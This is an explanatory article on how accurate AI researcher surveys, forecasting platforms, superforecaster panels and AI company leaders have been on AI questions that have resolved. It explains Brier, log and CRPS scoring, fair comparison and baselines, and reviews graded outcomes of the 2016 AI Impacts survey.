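# How accurate AI researcher surveys, forecasting platforms, superforecasters and lab leaders have been on AI questions that have resolved

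## Who forecasts AI progress, and what counts as a resolved question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the mental work people do. AI researchers, professional forecasters, bettors and the heads of AI companies publish estimates of when such a system will arrive, and these estimates differ by years or decades. They differ partly because people define AGI differently. In a review for the American research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in use. The least demanding requires human-level performance on most economically valuable work, while another requires a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution. But the researchers also report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same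 data, often reach very different conclusions.

AGI has not arrived, so nobody can compare forecasters by how accurate their predictions of it were. But the same kinds of forecaster have also made shorter-term predictions about test scores, computing power and company spending, and many of those have resolved. Which kind of source has been most accurate on those questions? And does being right about a test score two years ahead give anyone a reason to trust the same source on AGI?

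### Four kinds of source

A researcher survey asks many specialists the same questions at one time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey up to that time. In October 2023 the team wrote to people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered, about 15% of those with working addresses. The team offered each respondent $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, after a pilot in which payment raised the response rate. The amount did not depend on how careful the answers were.

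The headline number from such a survey combines many individual forecasts. For each milestone, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the number of years, while the other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves across people. The published "50% by" year is when the averaged curve reaches 50%, and it may be a year that no respondent named.

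The survey's forecasts depend heavily on how a question is worded. One question asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given dates and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which wording gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally. Respondents do not revise their forecasts after the survey. The team ran similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, each time with a new mailing list, so comparing the surveys shows how opinion in the field changes.

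Forecasting platforms and prediction markets collect forecasts continuously. On Metaculus, the best-known platform for AI questions, users choose which questions to answer, enter a probability or a range of dates, and change it whenever they want. The site combines their entries into one crowd forecast, often a weighted median, and rewards accuracy through a scoring rule. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, the price implies roughly a 30% chance of the event.

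Sarma and colleagues credit both with reacting to news faster than an annual survey can, but worry that the participants, who select themselves, may lean towards technologists of a particular outlook. Traders' money stays locked up until a question closes, which discourages trading on distant questions, and in a market with little trading, a rich trader with a stake in AI companies could move the price. These sources are also difficult to grade because their forecasts change over time. The crowd's forecast on the last day before the deadline is usually easier to get right than its forecast a year earlier, so any comparison has to fix the lead time, meaning the time between a forecast and its resolution.

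A recruited panel is smaller, and the organisers choose who sits on it. They usually recruit domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave the name to the top 2% of forecasters by accuracy in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The company Good Judgment Inc has since certified a small number of others from its own open tournaments. The institute describes superforecasters' record as one in geopolitical forecasting, so their skill at AI questions had yet to be shown.

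The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs its own tournaments, has used such panels in two projects. Between June and October 2022 it convened 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity that rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Unlike survey respondents, participants debated one another. Most of what they discussed lies far in the future, but the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of their questions that resolved by mid-2025. The newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gathers monthly forecasts from over 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. LEAP is closer in size to a survey, but it returns to the same people.

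Company leaders and other insiders mostly make forecasts as remarks, some of which are easier to check than others. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026". This is nearly impossible to get wrong, because someone who thinks the chance is 5% and someone who thinks it is 60% might both write "could". Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast gives a window but no probability, and anyone checking it would first need to settle which abilities make a system powerful enough. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade" and added that it could take much longer.

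The best reason to listen to insiders is that they see work outsiders don't. But their money and reputation also depend on what others believe. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing the most in AI often make the most aggressive claims about timelines, so the spending and the claims don't independently confirm each other.

People also forecast AI with models, by projecting how much computing power will be available or simply by extending a trend line. A mechanical prediction such as "the trend continues" is useful as a baseline forecast, because comparing human forecasts with it shows whether human judgment adds any accuracy.

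### What makes a question resolvable

A question is resolved when someone has determined its outcome under rules stated in advance. It needs a deadline and an event described precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether it happened. It also needs a source for determining the outcome, such as a named data series, a document or a judge, which is the part question writers most easily neglect.

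Many AI questions concern benchmarks, which are sets of test problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. People use them to compare different AI systems, or the same company's systems over time. One of the most widely used, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), covers 57 subjects. When it appeared in 2020, OpenAI's model GPT-3 scored about 43%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts.

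Sarma and colleagues offer, as a typical short-range question, whether an AI system will score above 90% on MMLU by 2025. The deadline is slightly ambiguous, since "by 2025" could mean the first day of the year or the last. The question also doesn't specify a source for the score. Developers often report scores obtained with non-standard prompting, and outside testers often get substantially lower ones, so near the 90% line the answer could depend on whose figure is used. Nor does the question specify which systems count. In 2025 Meta submitted to a public leaderboard a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the one it released. A careful question writer has to include or exclude such a version before anyone knows its score.

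Even a perfectly written benchmark question resolves on a score, which can rise because test problems leak into training data or because a developer optimises for the test. A forecaster who predicted an MMLU score correctly only by anticipating a leak would have learned very little about AGI.

Spending questions can be resolved from better sources, because listed companies publish accounts. An invented example is whether Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta will together invest more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, a threshold close to the annual figure that Sarma and colleagues give for these firms. The accounts report capital spending on long-lived assets of every kind, so Amazon's warehouses are counted with its data centres, and Microsoft's financial year ends in June. A usable version would ask for capital spending as each company reports it, over four named quarters,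 and would say whether leased equipment counts. It could be resolved by adding the reported figures, but it would measure something slightly different from what people wanted to know. Expert panels do get similar questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave of LEAP questions that included company valuations and the building of very large data centres.

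The researcher surveys are harder to grade because of how their questions are worded. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", which they defined as when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. They told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. A task may therefore be feasible even if no company has demonstrated it. This means a checker can use a demonstration to establish a "yes" with much more confidence than they can establish a "no", and some milestones that look late may have been reached unnoticed.

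When no outside source can resolve a question, organisers sometimes have the forecasters judge the outcome themselves. One LEAP question asks which of several scenarios the state of AI in 2030 will most resemble, and panelists predicted what share of the panel would pick each one. A poll in 2030 can resolve the question, but it will establish only the panel's opinion. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to pick the "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected that the institute's report had presented the figure as a probability, and the institute changed the wording.

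Questions about AGI have the same problem. A platform has to define AGI with concrete criteria, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this makes the definition narrower and easier to meet, which probably makes platform forecasts earlier than survey forecasts.

### Accuracy, calibration and directional bias

People use "track record" for at least three properties of a forecaster, and a source can do well on one and badly on another.

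Accuracy is how close the stated probability or predicted number came to what happened. Forecasting researchers usually average it over many questions. The Brier score, for instance, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about seven times in ten. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. If half the questions in a set resolve "yes", someone who answers 50% to every one is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped distinguish the questions that resolve "yes" from those that resolve "no".

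Directional bias is a tendency to forecast progress as consistently too slow or consistently too fast. It is easiest to see in numerical forecasts. If one forecaster's predicted scores fall on both sides of the true scores, while another's are always 10 points too low, their average errors may be the same size. The second forecaster could be more useful, because a reader who expects the pattern to continue can add 10 points to each forecast.

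A calibration check can miss this bias completely. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of ten questions asking whether AI will reach some milestone, and 50% to each of ten more asking whether AI will fail to reach some other milestone. Seven of the first ten resolve "yes", and so do three of the second ten. Since ten of the twenty questions resolve "yes", the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, but they underestimated progress in both sets, because AI reached seven of the ten milestones in each and they expected five.

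A single event is not enough to measure any of these properties. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and it arrives, the forecast scores poorly, but events with a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Distinguishing a bad forecaster from an unlucky one requires many comparable forecasts.

### RAND's assessment of the field

Sarma and colleagues describe this gap when they write that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". They explain that many forecasters and platforms have begun to build track records that outsiders can evaluate, but that there is no way to assess calibration on AGI in particular. Older predictions of AGI do not help with this, because people mostly made them informally, with vague targets and no systematic tracking.

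They doubt that a good short-range record would settle the matter, because a forecaster might be well calibrated on precise questions with near deadlines and poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones. They also see no empirical basis for weighing AI researchers' knowledge of the technology against superforecasters' forecasting skill when predicting AGI. Among the signals available to governments, they rate trends in computing power and capital investment as highly robust, but they rate specific AGI dates as low in robustness. These ratings cover how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict.

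The RAND review assesses published literature and adds no new data. Its authors disclose that language models drafted most of the text, which they then checked and revised. Its main proposal is to run frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, record how each type of forecaster does, and work out how to turn those records into weights for longer-range predictions. The review calls the last step an open problem. The problem is open, but "no empirical basis" seems too strong, because researchers, superforecasters and online crowds have sometimes forecast the same AI benchmarks, and the outcomes are evidence about how to weight them, at least over the one or two years that such questions cover.

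## How a past forecast is turned into a score

Scoring a forecast requires a probability and an outcome. Suppose that in 2022 two forecasters estimated how likely an AI system was to pass a difficult exam by the end of 2024. One said 2%, the other said 9%, and a system passed. Both thought the event was unlikely, but the one who said 9% was closer. How much closer depends on the scoring rule, the formula that converts a probability and an outcome into a number.

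### The Brier score and the log score

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is

$$(p - y)^2$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Checkers average it over all the questions, and lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The forecaster who said 2% scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.960, and the one who said 9% scores 0.828.

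Another version of the Brier score adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", so it runs from 0 to 2. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses this version, in which a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which version each one uses.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened: $\ln p$ if the event happened and $\ln(1-p)$ if it didn't. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. Here the scores are ln 0.02 = −3.91 and ln 0.09 = −2.41. Many statisticians put a minus sign in front so that lower is better, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) do in their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

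The Brier scores of these two forecasters, who gave 2% and 9%, are close, with a gap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their log scores differ by 1.50, the natural logarithm of 4.5, because 9% is 4.5 times 2%. Going from 20% to 90% also multiplies the probability by 4.5, so it changes the log score by the same amount. But it changes the Brier score by 0.63, nearly five times as much as going from 2% to 9%.

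The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster scores better. If one forecaster gives 2% to each of a hundred questions, another gives 9%, and five of the events happen, the 2% forecaster has the better Brier score (0.048 against 0.049, where lower is better), but the 9% forecaster has the better logarithmic score (0.210 against 0.215, where lower is also better).

| | Brier, said 2% | Brier, said 9% | Log, said 2% | Log, said 9% |
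|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.960 | 0.828 | −3.91 | −2.41 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.0004 | 0.0081 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Average, 5 of 100 happen | 0.0484 | 0.0491 | −0.215 | −0.210 |

The person who said 2% has the better average Brier score, and the person who said 9% has the better average log score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that sound scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the checker has to choose a rule that suits the purpose. Someone deciding whether to prepare for an unlikely event may care a lot about the difference between a 1-in-50 chance and a 1-in-11 chance, which favours the log score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

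Under the log score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity, and no later success can raise their average. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. Even within those limits, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if they are wrong.

### Why honest probabilities earn the best score

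Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores people by the probability they gave to the correct outcome, so that 80% on an event that happens scores 0.8. Under that rule, someone forecasting whether a fair die will land on six would average 0.72 with the honest answer, about 17%, but 0.80 with an answer of 5%, because the lower answer scores better on the five rolls in six that aren't a six. Under the log score, the honest answer averages −0.45 and the 5% answer averages −0.54, so the honest answer scores better.

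For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows why. If someone believes the chance is $q$ but states $p$, the score they expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The term $q(1-q)$ comes from the uncertainty of the question itself and is the same whatever the forecaster states.

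Most survey respondents and company leaders never expected anyone to score their forecasts, so they weren't trying to game a score. A proper scoring rule is still important when someone grades them afterwards, because an improper rule would tend to rank a forecaster who exaggerated above one who had the odds right.

### Scoring a forecast of a number

Many AI questions ask for a benchmark score, an amount of computing power or a year. A careful forecaster answers with a range of values and a probability for each part of it. If $F(x)$ is the probability they gave to a result of $x$ or lower, and $y$ is the actual result, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

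$$\int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\right)^2 dx.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ equals 1 when the result is at or below $x$, and 0 otherwise. As Gneiting and Raftery (2004) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the score amounts to adding up the Brier scores for the question "will the result be $x$ or lower?" over every possible $x$. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the quantity predicted.

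If the best AI score on a test turns out to be 70, someone who predicted exactly 60 gets a CRPS of 10, the distance between forecast and result. Someone who spread their probability evenly from 50 to 70 gets 6.7, although their range also centres on 60, because they gave some chance to results near 70. If the result had been 60, the exact forecast would have scored 0 and the spread-out forecast would have scored 1.7.

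For numerical forecasts, the log score uses the forecaster's probability density at the actual result instead of a probability. It ignores how much probability the forecaster placed on nearby values. If the range above had ended at 69, its CRPS would have worsened only from 6.7 to 7.3, but its log score would have been minus infinity. To prevent this, Metaculus adds a small amount of probability, spread evenly, to every numerical forecast.

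### From a survey answer to a probability

Survey answers rarely include a probability for the year in which someone checks them. Suppose a researcher gave a milestone a 10% chance by year 5 and a 50% chance by year 10, and the checker needs the probability by year 8. Year 8 is three fifths of the way from year 5 to year 10, so a straight line between those two points gives 10% + 3/5 × 40% = 34%.

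The researcher never said 34%, and other ways of filling the gap are just as legitimate. A gamma curve, which Grace and colleagues fitted to their respondents' answers, gives about 33% when it runs through the same two points. A checker who doesn't interpolate would use the last probability the forecast had reached by year 8, which is 10%. If the milestone has happened by then, the straight line and the gamma curve both give a Brier score of about 0.44, while using 10% gives 0.81.

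Levermore (2023) rounded down in this way when he graded the 2016 researcher survey. He warned that rounding down made the researchers look more conservative than they were, which worsened their score. He estimated that this and another simplification raised their Brier score by roughly 5 to 10%.

The shape of the curve matters more before the first date a respondent gave. In the example above, a straight line from zero gives a 6% chance by year 3, while the gamma curve gives about 2%. If the milestone arrives that early, the log score is about −2.8 with the straight line and −4 with the gamma curve, a difference due entirely to the checker's choice of curve. Large surprises in AI tend to fall in this period, because they came before the year by which people had given them a 10% chance of happening.

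The two question wordings that produced such different HLMI dates also produce different scores. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked for dates gave a median of 10 years for a 50% chance of AI writing a top-forty song, while those asked for probabilities gave a median of 27.5% for the same 10 years. If AI reaches the milestone within 10 years, the first answer gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the second gets 0.53, though both reflect the same population's view of the same event. Levermore graded only the respondents who gave years, because the others had been asked about dates 10 or more years ahead, which had not yet arrived.

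### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing the average scores of different sources is fair only if they answered the same questions, at the same time, with access to the same information. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a standing test that compares language models with human forecasters, was designed to meet these conditions. It drew the human questions from the set given to the models and made everyone's answers due on the same date. It replaced missing forecasts with the crowd's forecast for questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and with 50% for the rest.

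Even a small difference in timing can affect a forecast's score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, compared market prices from two dates ten days apart for 3,175 ForecastBench questions. The earlier prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the later ones 0.0767, so ten days of news and trading cut the error by about 9%. A platform forecast made a year after a survey could have a much larger advantage.

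Metaculus averages a person's score over the whole life of a question, weighting each forecast by how long it stood. In one of its examples, someone skips the first day of a five-day question, forecasts 40% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth, and receives a score that combines all three forecasts. This gives people a reason to forecast early, but it mixes forecasts with different lead times. To compare a platform with a survey from October 2023, a checker should use only the crowd forecast that stood that month. Metaculus calls a score at one chosen moment a spot score.

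A score depends as much on what forecasters could see as on when they answered. Metaculus often hides the crowd forecast at the start of a tournament question, because people could otherwise score fairly well by copying it. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts they had put in its prompt. Its good score on those questions therefore came mostly from the market forecasts.

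A crowd's median also has an advantage over a single person's forecast, even when the crowd has no more expertise. Suppose one person says 20% and another says 80%. Whatever happens, one scores 0.64 and the other 0.04, an average of 0.34. Their combined forecast of 50% scores 0.25, so averaging reduces the error by 0.09. The effect is large in practice. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that taking the median improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual participants. Comparing a platform's crowd forecast with one company leader's prediction gives the crowd this advantage. Comparing medians with medians, or individuals with individuals, removes most of it.

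### Adjusting for difficulty

Raw average scores mislead when sources have answered different questions, as they often have, because the expected score depends partly on the question. A forecaster who knows an event's exact probability $q$ still expects a Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* illustrates this with 50 rare-event questions and 50 coin-toss questions. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no special insight into the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A second forecaster has no insight into the rare events but knows enough about the coin tosses to score 0.15 on them instead of 0.25, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better, lower score, although foreseeing rare events may be far more valuable.

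People who choose their own questions can improve their average Brier score by skipping the most uncertain ones. According to a theorem in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), someone whose average is 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Answering would make their average worse in expectation even if they knew the probability exactly. In an analysis of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the questions and 0.5% to the models. The second figure is uncertain because there were only seven models, and people may differ more than these models did, but differences between questions can clearly affect scores much more than differences between forecasters.

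To adjust for question difficulty, scorers usually compare forecasters within each question before averaging. The simplest relative score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the crowd's, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the crowd. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) instead compares each forecast with the median of the 11 before it, each from a different person, which also adjusts for timing.

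A standardised score goes further, subtracting the average Brier score on the question and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores differed. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) ranks forecasters this way. In the exam example, if the average was 0.90 and the standard deviation 0.06, the forecaster who said 2% gets +1.0 and the one who said 9% gets −1.2. The gap looks larger than it did on the raw scale because few people were far from the average. The division can also inflate trivial differences. If everyone says between 1% and 3% and the event doesn't happen, the difference between 1% and 3% counts as much as a major disagreement on another question.

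Metaculus' Peer score is the average difference between a person's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100.

ForecastBench has to compare forecasters who may share no questions at all, so Bastani and colleagues estimate how hard each question was and adjust for it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{Brier score} - \text{question's difficulty} + \text{average difficulty}.$$

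Bastani and colleagues measure the difficulty of a market question by the market's Brier score. For other questions, they use a statistical model that separates the effect of the question from the effect of the forecaster. They acknowledge that this gets less reliable as forecasters have fewer questions in common. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had none in common, so the comparison between them relied entirely on other models that had answered some of the questions given to each.

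None of these adjusted scores can reveal an error that everyone shared. Peer scores on a Metaculus question always add up to zero, even if every forecaster gave the correct outcome a 5% chance. The raw probabilities and the direction of the errors are more informative than relative scores for judging whether a whole field underestimated AI progress.

### Baselines

A forecast can instead be compared with a fixed baseline, which doesn't depend on how the other forecasters did. The most common baseline gives every outcome the same chance. On a yes-or-no question that means answering 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, and on a numerical question it means spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. Picking a probability at random does worse than answering 50%, with an average score of 0.33.

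Beating a constant forecast of 50% is a weak test. If only one question in ten resolves "yes", someone who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about any particular question. They would have to guess the one-in-ten rate beforehand, but question writers ask about many dramatic events that are obviously unlikely, which makes a low rate easier to guess. Metaculus itself calls the 50% baseline "pretty easy to beat". But a score close to 0.25 does not prove ignorance. As Metaculus staff argued in a review of the platform's AI forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will score about that badly if the questions are close to coin tosses.

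The baselines "no change" and "the trend continues" are harder to beat. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 50% in early 2022, after rising 8 points a year, and forecasters had to predict the best score in early 2024. The "no change" forecast is 50%, and the "trend continues" forecast is 66%. If the result is 80%, those forecasts miss by 30 and 14 points. A person who predicted 62% misses by 18, which is better than assuming no change but worse than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either kind of baseline overall.

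The checker also has to choose how to calculate these baselines. If a training run's computing power went from 10 units to 30 and then 90, continuing the last absolute increase gives 150, while continuing the tripling gives 270. The checker can also fit the trend to the last year or the last five. A checker who makes these choices after seeing the result can produce a baseline that beats any forecaster, so they should choose the method first and use only data that was available on the forecast date.

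To get a Brier or log score, the checker also has to turn the mechanical prediction into a probability. One way is to apply the same method to earlier years and measure its errors. A "no change" forecast that gives every new event a 0% chance gets a perfect score if none happens, but a log score of minus infinity if any does.

### When a source gives only a date

If a company leader says "2029" and adds no probability, a checker can measure how many years off the date was once the event happens. Gneiting and Raftery show that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) reduces to this distance when a forecaster names a single value, so bare dates and full forecasts can be scored on the same scale. But this treats the bare date as a claim of complete certainty, which is rarely what the speaker meant.

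A more lenient reading is that the speaker thought the event had an even chance of happening by 2029. The Brier score at the end of 2029 is then 0.25 whether or not the event has happened, so it is uninformative. To get a probability for any other year, the checker has to assume how uncertain the speaker was. Suppose someone named 2030 and the event happens by 2027. If the checker assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, the implied probability of the event happening by then is 7%, and the Brier score is 0.87. With a standard deviation of six years, the probability is 31% and the score is 0.48. The scores differ only because the checker assumed a different standard deviation.

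A window is easier to grade when it has a stated confidence level. Without one, a checker can only record the window's width and whether the result fell inside. For a 90% window, Gneiting and Raftery's interval score, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, adds 0.2 points for each year of width and 4 points for each year by which the result falls outside. If the event happens in 2032, a window of 2026 to 2030 scores 8.8 and a window of 2026 to 2036 scores 2.

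Several dated predictions from the same person allow a rough test of whether that person tends to predict dates that are too early or too late. The checker counts how many events happened before the predicted date and how many had not happened by then, and has to include every prediction whose date has passed. Counting only events that have already happened would make forecasters look too cautious even if they had no bias. In 2026, for example, that sample would include an event forecast for 2030 that happened in 2025, but miss one forecast for 2030 that will happen in 2035.

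## AI researcher surveys: the milestones that have come due

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The surveys are best known for their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive, but they have also asked when AI will manage narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Some of these narrower forecasts can now be checked, because either the predicted date has passed or AI managed the task before then.

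### Who took part

The first survey went to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them (21%) replied. In summer 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the people who had published at the same conferences in 2021. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 738 respondents. The 2023 survey drew its participants from six venues.

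In December 2024 the team invited 19,874 people who had published at those six venues in 2023. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 2,052 replied (10%), and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old.

These surveys mostly reach academics, who made up 82% of respondents in 2016. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that people in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The team behind the latest survey thinks it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the survey gets its mailing list. Sarma and colleagues worry that such surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

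Baobao Zhang, a co-author of the 2016 survey, ran a separate one with another team in 2019. They reworded many questions, so most of the answers are hard to compare with AI Impacts' results. But a team member said in a comment under the forum post *2022 ai expert survey results* that people who had also answered in 2016 got exactly the same questions, including the milestones. Asking the same people twice shows whether they changed their minds. In AI Impacts' surveys, a shift in the answers could also come from a change in who responded.

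Each respondent sees only a few of the tasks. The 2016 survey had 32 tasks, and between 24 and 52 people answered about each. The 2023 survey had 39, with about 250 people per task.

### How wording changes the forecasts

Like the 2023 survey, the 2016 one asked some researchers for years and others for probabilities. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) shows how poorly the answers matched on one milestone, AI sorting unfamiliar images into classes. Researchers asked for a year gave it an even chance by about 2020, while those asked for a probability gave it an even chance by 2026.

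Grace and colleagues say the probability wording produces systematically later forecasts, but the pattern is less regular for individual tasks. Levermore checked ten of the 2016 tasks and found that the probability wording gave later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

Whether a forecast is judged accurate can depend on which wording of the survey question is graded. Levermore and Alexander both grade the respondents who were asked for a number of years. Those respondents' median for AI writing a good high-school history essay was seven years, or 2023, which Alexander calls exactly right. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published a figure that combines both wordings. It was 9.6 years, or 2026, which would be three years too late. For beating the best Go players after no more practice games than a human has played, the median was 8.5 years among respondents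 asked for years, and the combined figure was 17.6 years.

The gap between forecasts for "tasks" and "occupations" is even larger. In 2016, respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task 77 years before machines could do every job, although the two are nearly the same achievement. In the 2024 survey, the gap was still 56 years. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain it, but they suggest that respondents may think of physical work only when asked about jobs, or may be predicting when employers will adopt the machines.

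### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 forecasts

Levermore graded all 32 tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because a lab may take up to a year to do a task that is already "feasible", he compared the outcomes with the forecasts for five and a half years ahead. He counted a task as achieved only if an AI system had publicly done it, which gave ten achieved and 22 not. He was 90% confident that the true number achieved was between seven and 15, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

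The researchers' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore first reported 0.19 in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) and later revised it. Regrading a single task can change the score by about that much. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance, regrading it from "not done" to "done" raises the average over 32 tasks by 0.025.

He then tested whether the researchers would have done better by expecting faster or slower progress. Making every forecast 1.5 times longer worsened the score to 0.26 (he also gives 0.27), and making every forecast 1.5 times shorter worsened it to 0.29. Shifts by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25 and 0.24. The researchers therefore had no clear directional bias across the whole set. He rounded the forecasts down, which affects the size of these differences. With straight-line interpolation, the real forecasts still do best,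 but by much less, scoring about 0.22 compared with 0.23 for the longer ones and 0.25 for the shorter ones.

The overall balance hides opposite errors in different fields. Levermore observed that AI had progressed faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. On his rounding, six of the ten achieved tasks had only a 10% chance:

- making a video of a scene from a new angle
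- transcribing speech
- writing simple Python code
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no definite answer
- explaining an AI's moves in a game

These six account for 71% of the total penalty in the Brier score. Researchers had also given eight tasks at least a 50% chance, and AI had not done four of them: beating the best players at StarCraft, beating them at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry.

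Levermore also saw slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. When he randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31, but he did this only once, and the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27. A constant forecast of 28% for every task, which matches the researchers' expected total of nine, would have scored 0.216, compared with their 0.2125. The researchers predicted the number of achievements well, but varying their forecasts by task improved their score very little.

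Levermore warns that some of his judgements are subjective and that labs may have achieved more in private than they disclosed. He calls the work a quickly produced blog post and says it was probably too early to judge the researchers' accuracy well. He thinks his findings should make sceptics trust the researchers' timelines only slightly more, partly because accuracy on near-term tasks may not carry over to distant ones.

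### Alexander's challenge

Alexander graded the same 2016 forecasts in June 2023 and was at first impressed. He counted six that were too early and six that were too late. Beating the best humans at Angry Birds was the only task AI had failed to do by the date at which researchers had given it a 90% chance of success.

The 2022 survey made Alexander doubt this success. It used the same questions and had a similar response rate, 17%, though only 45 of its roughly 740 respondents had taken part in 2016. By his count, all nine milestones that had happened came earlier than the 2022 respondents' median dates. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

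AI had arguably done some of these tasks before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professional players at Texas hold 'em poker, including a World Series of Poker champion. Three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series. The 2022 respondents predicted that AI would reach that milestone in 2027.

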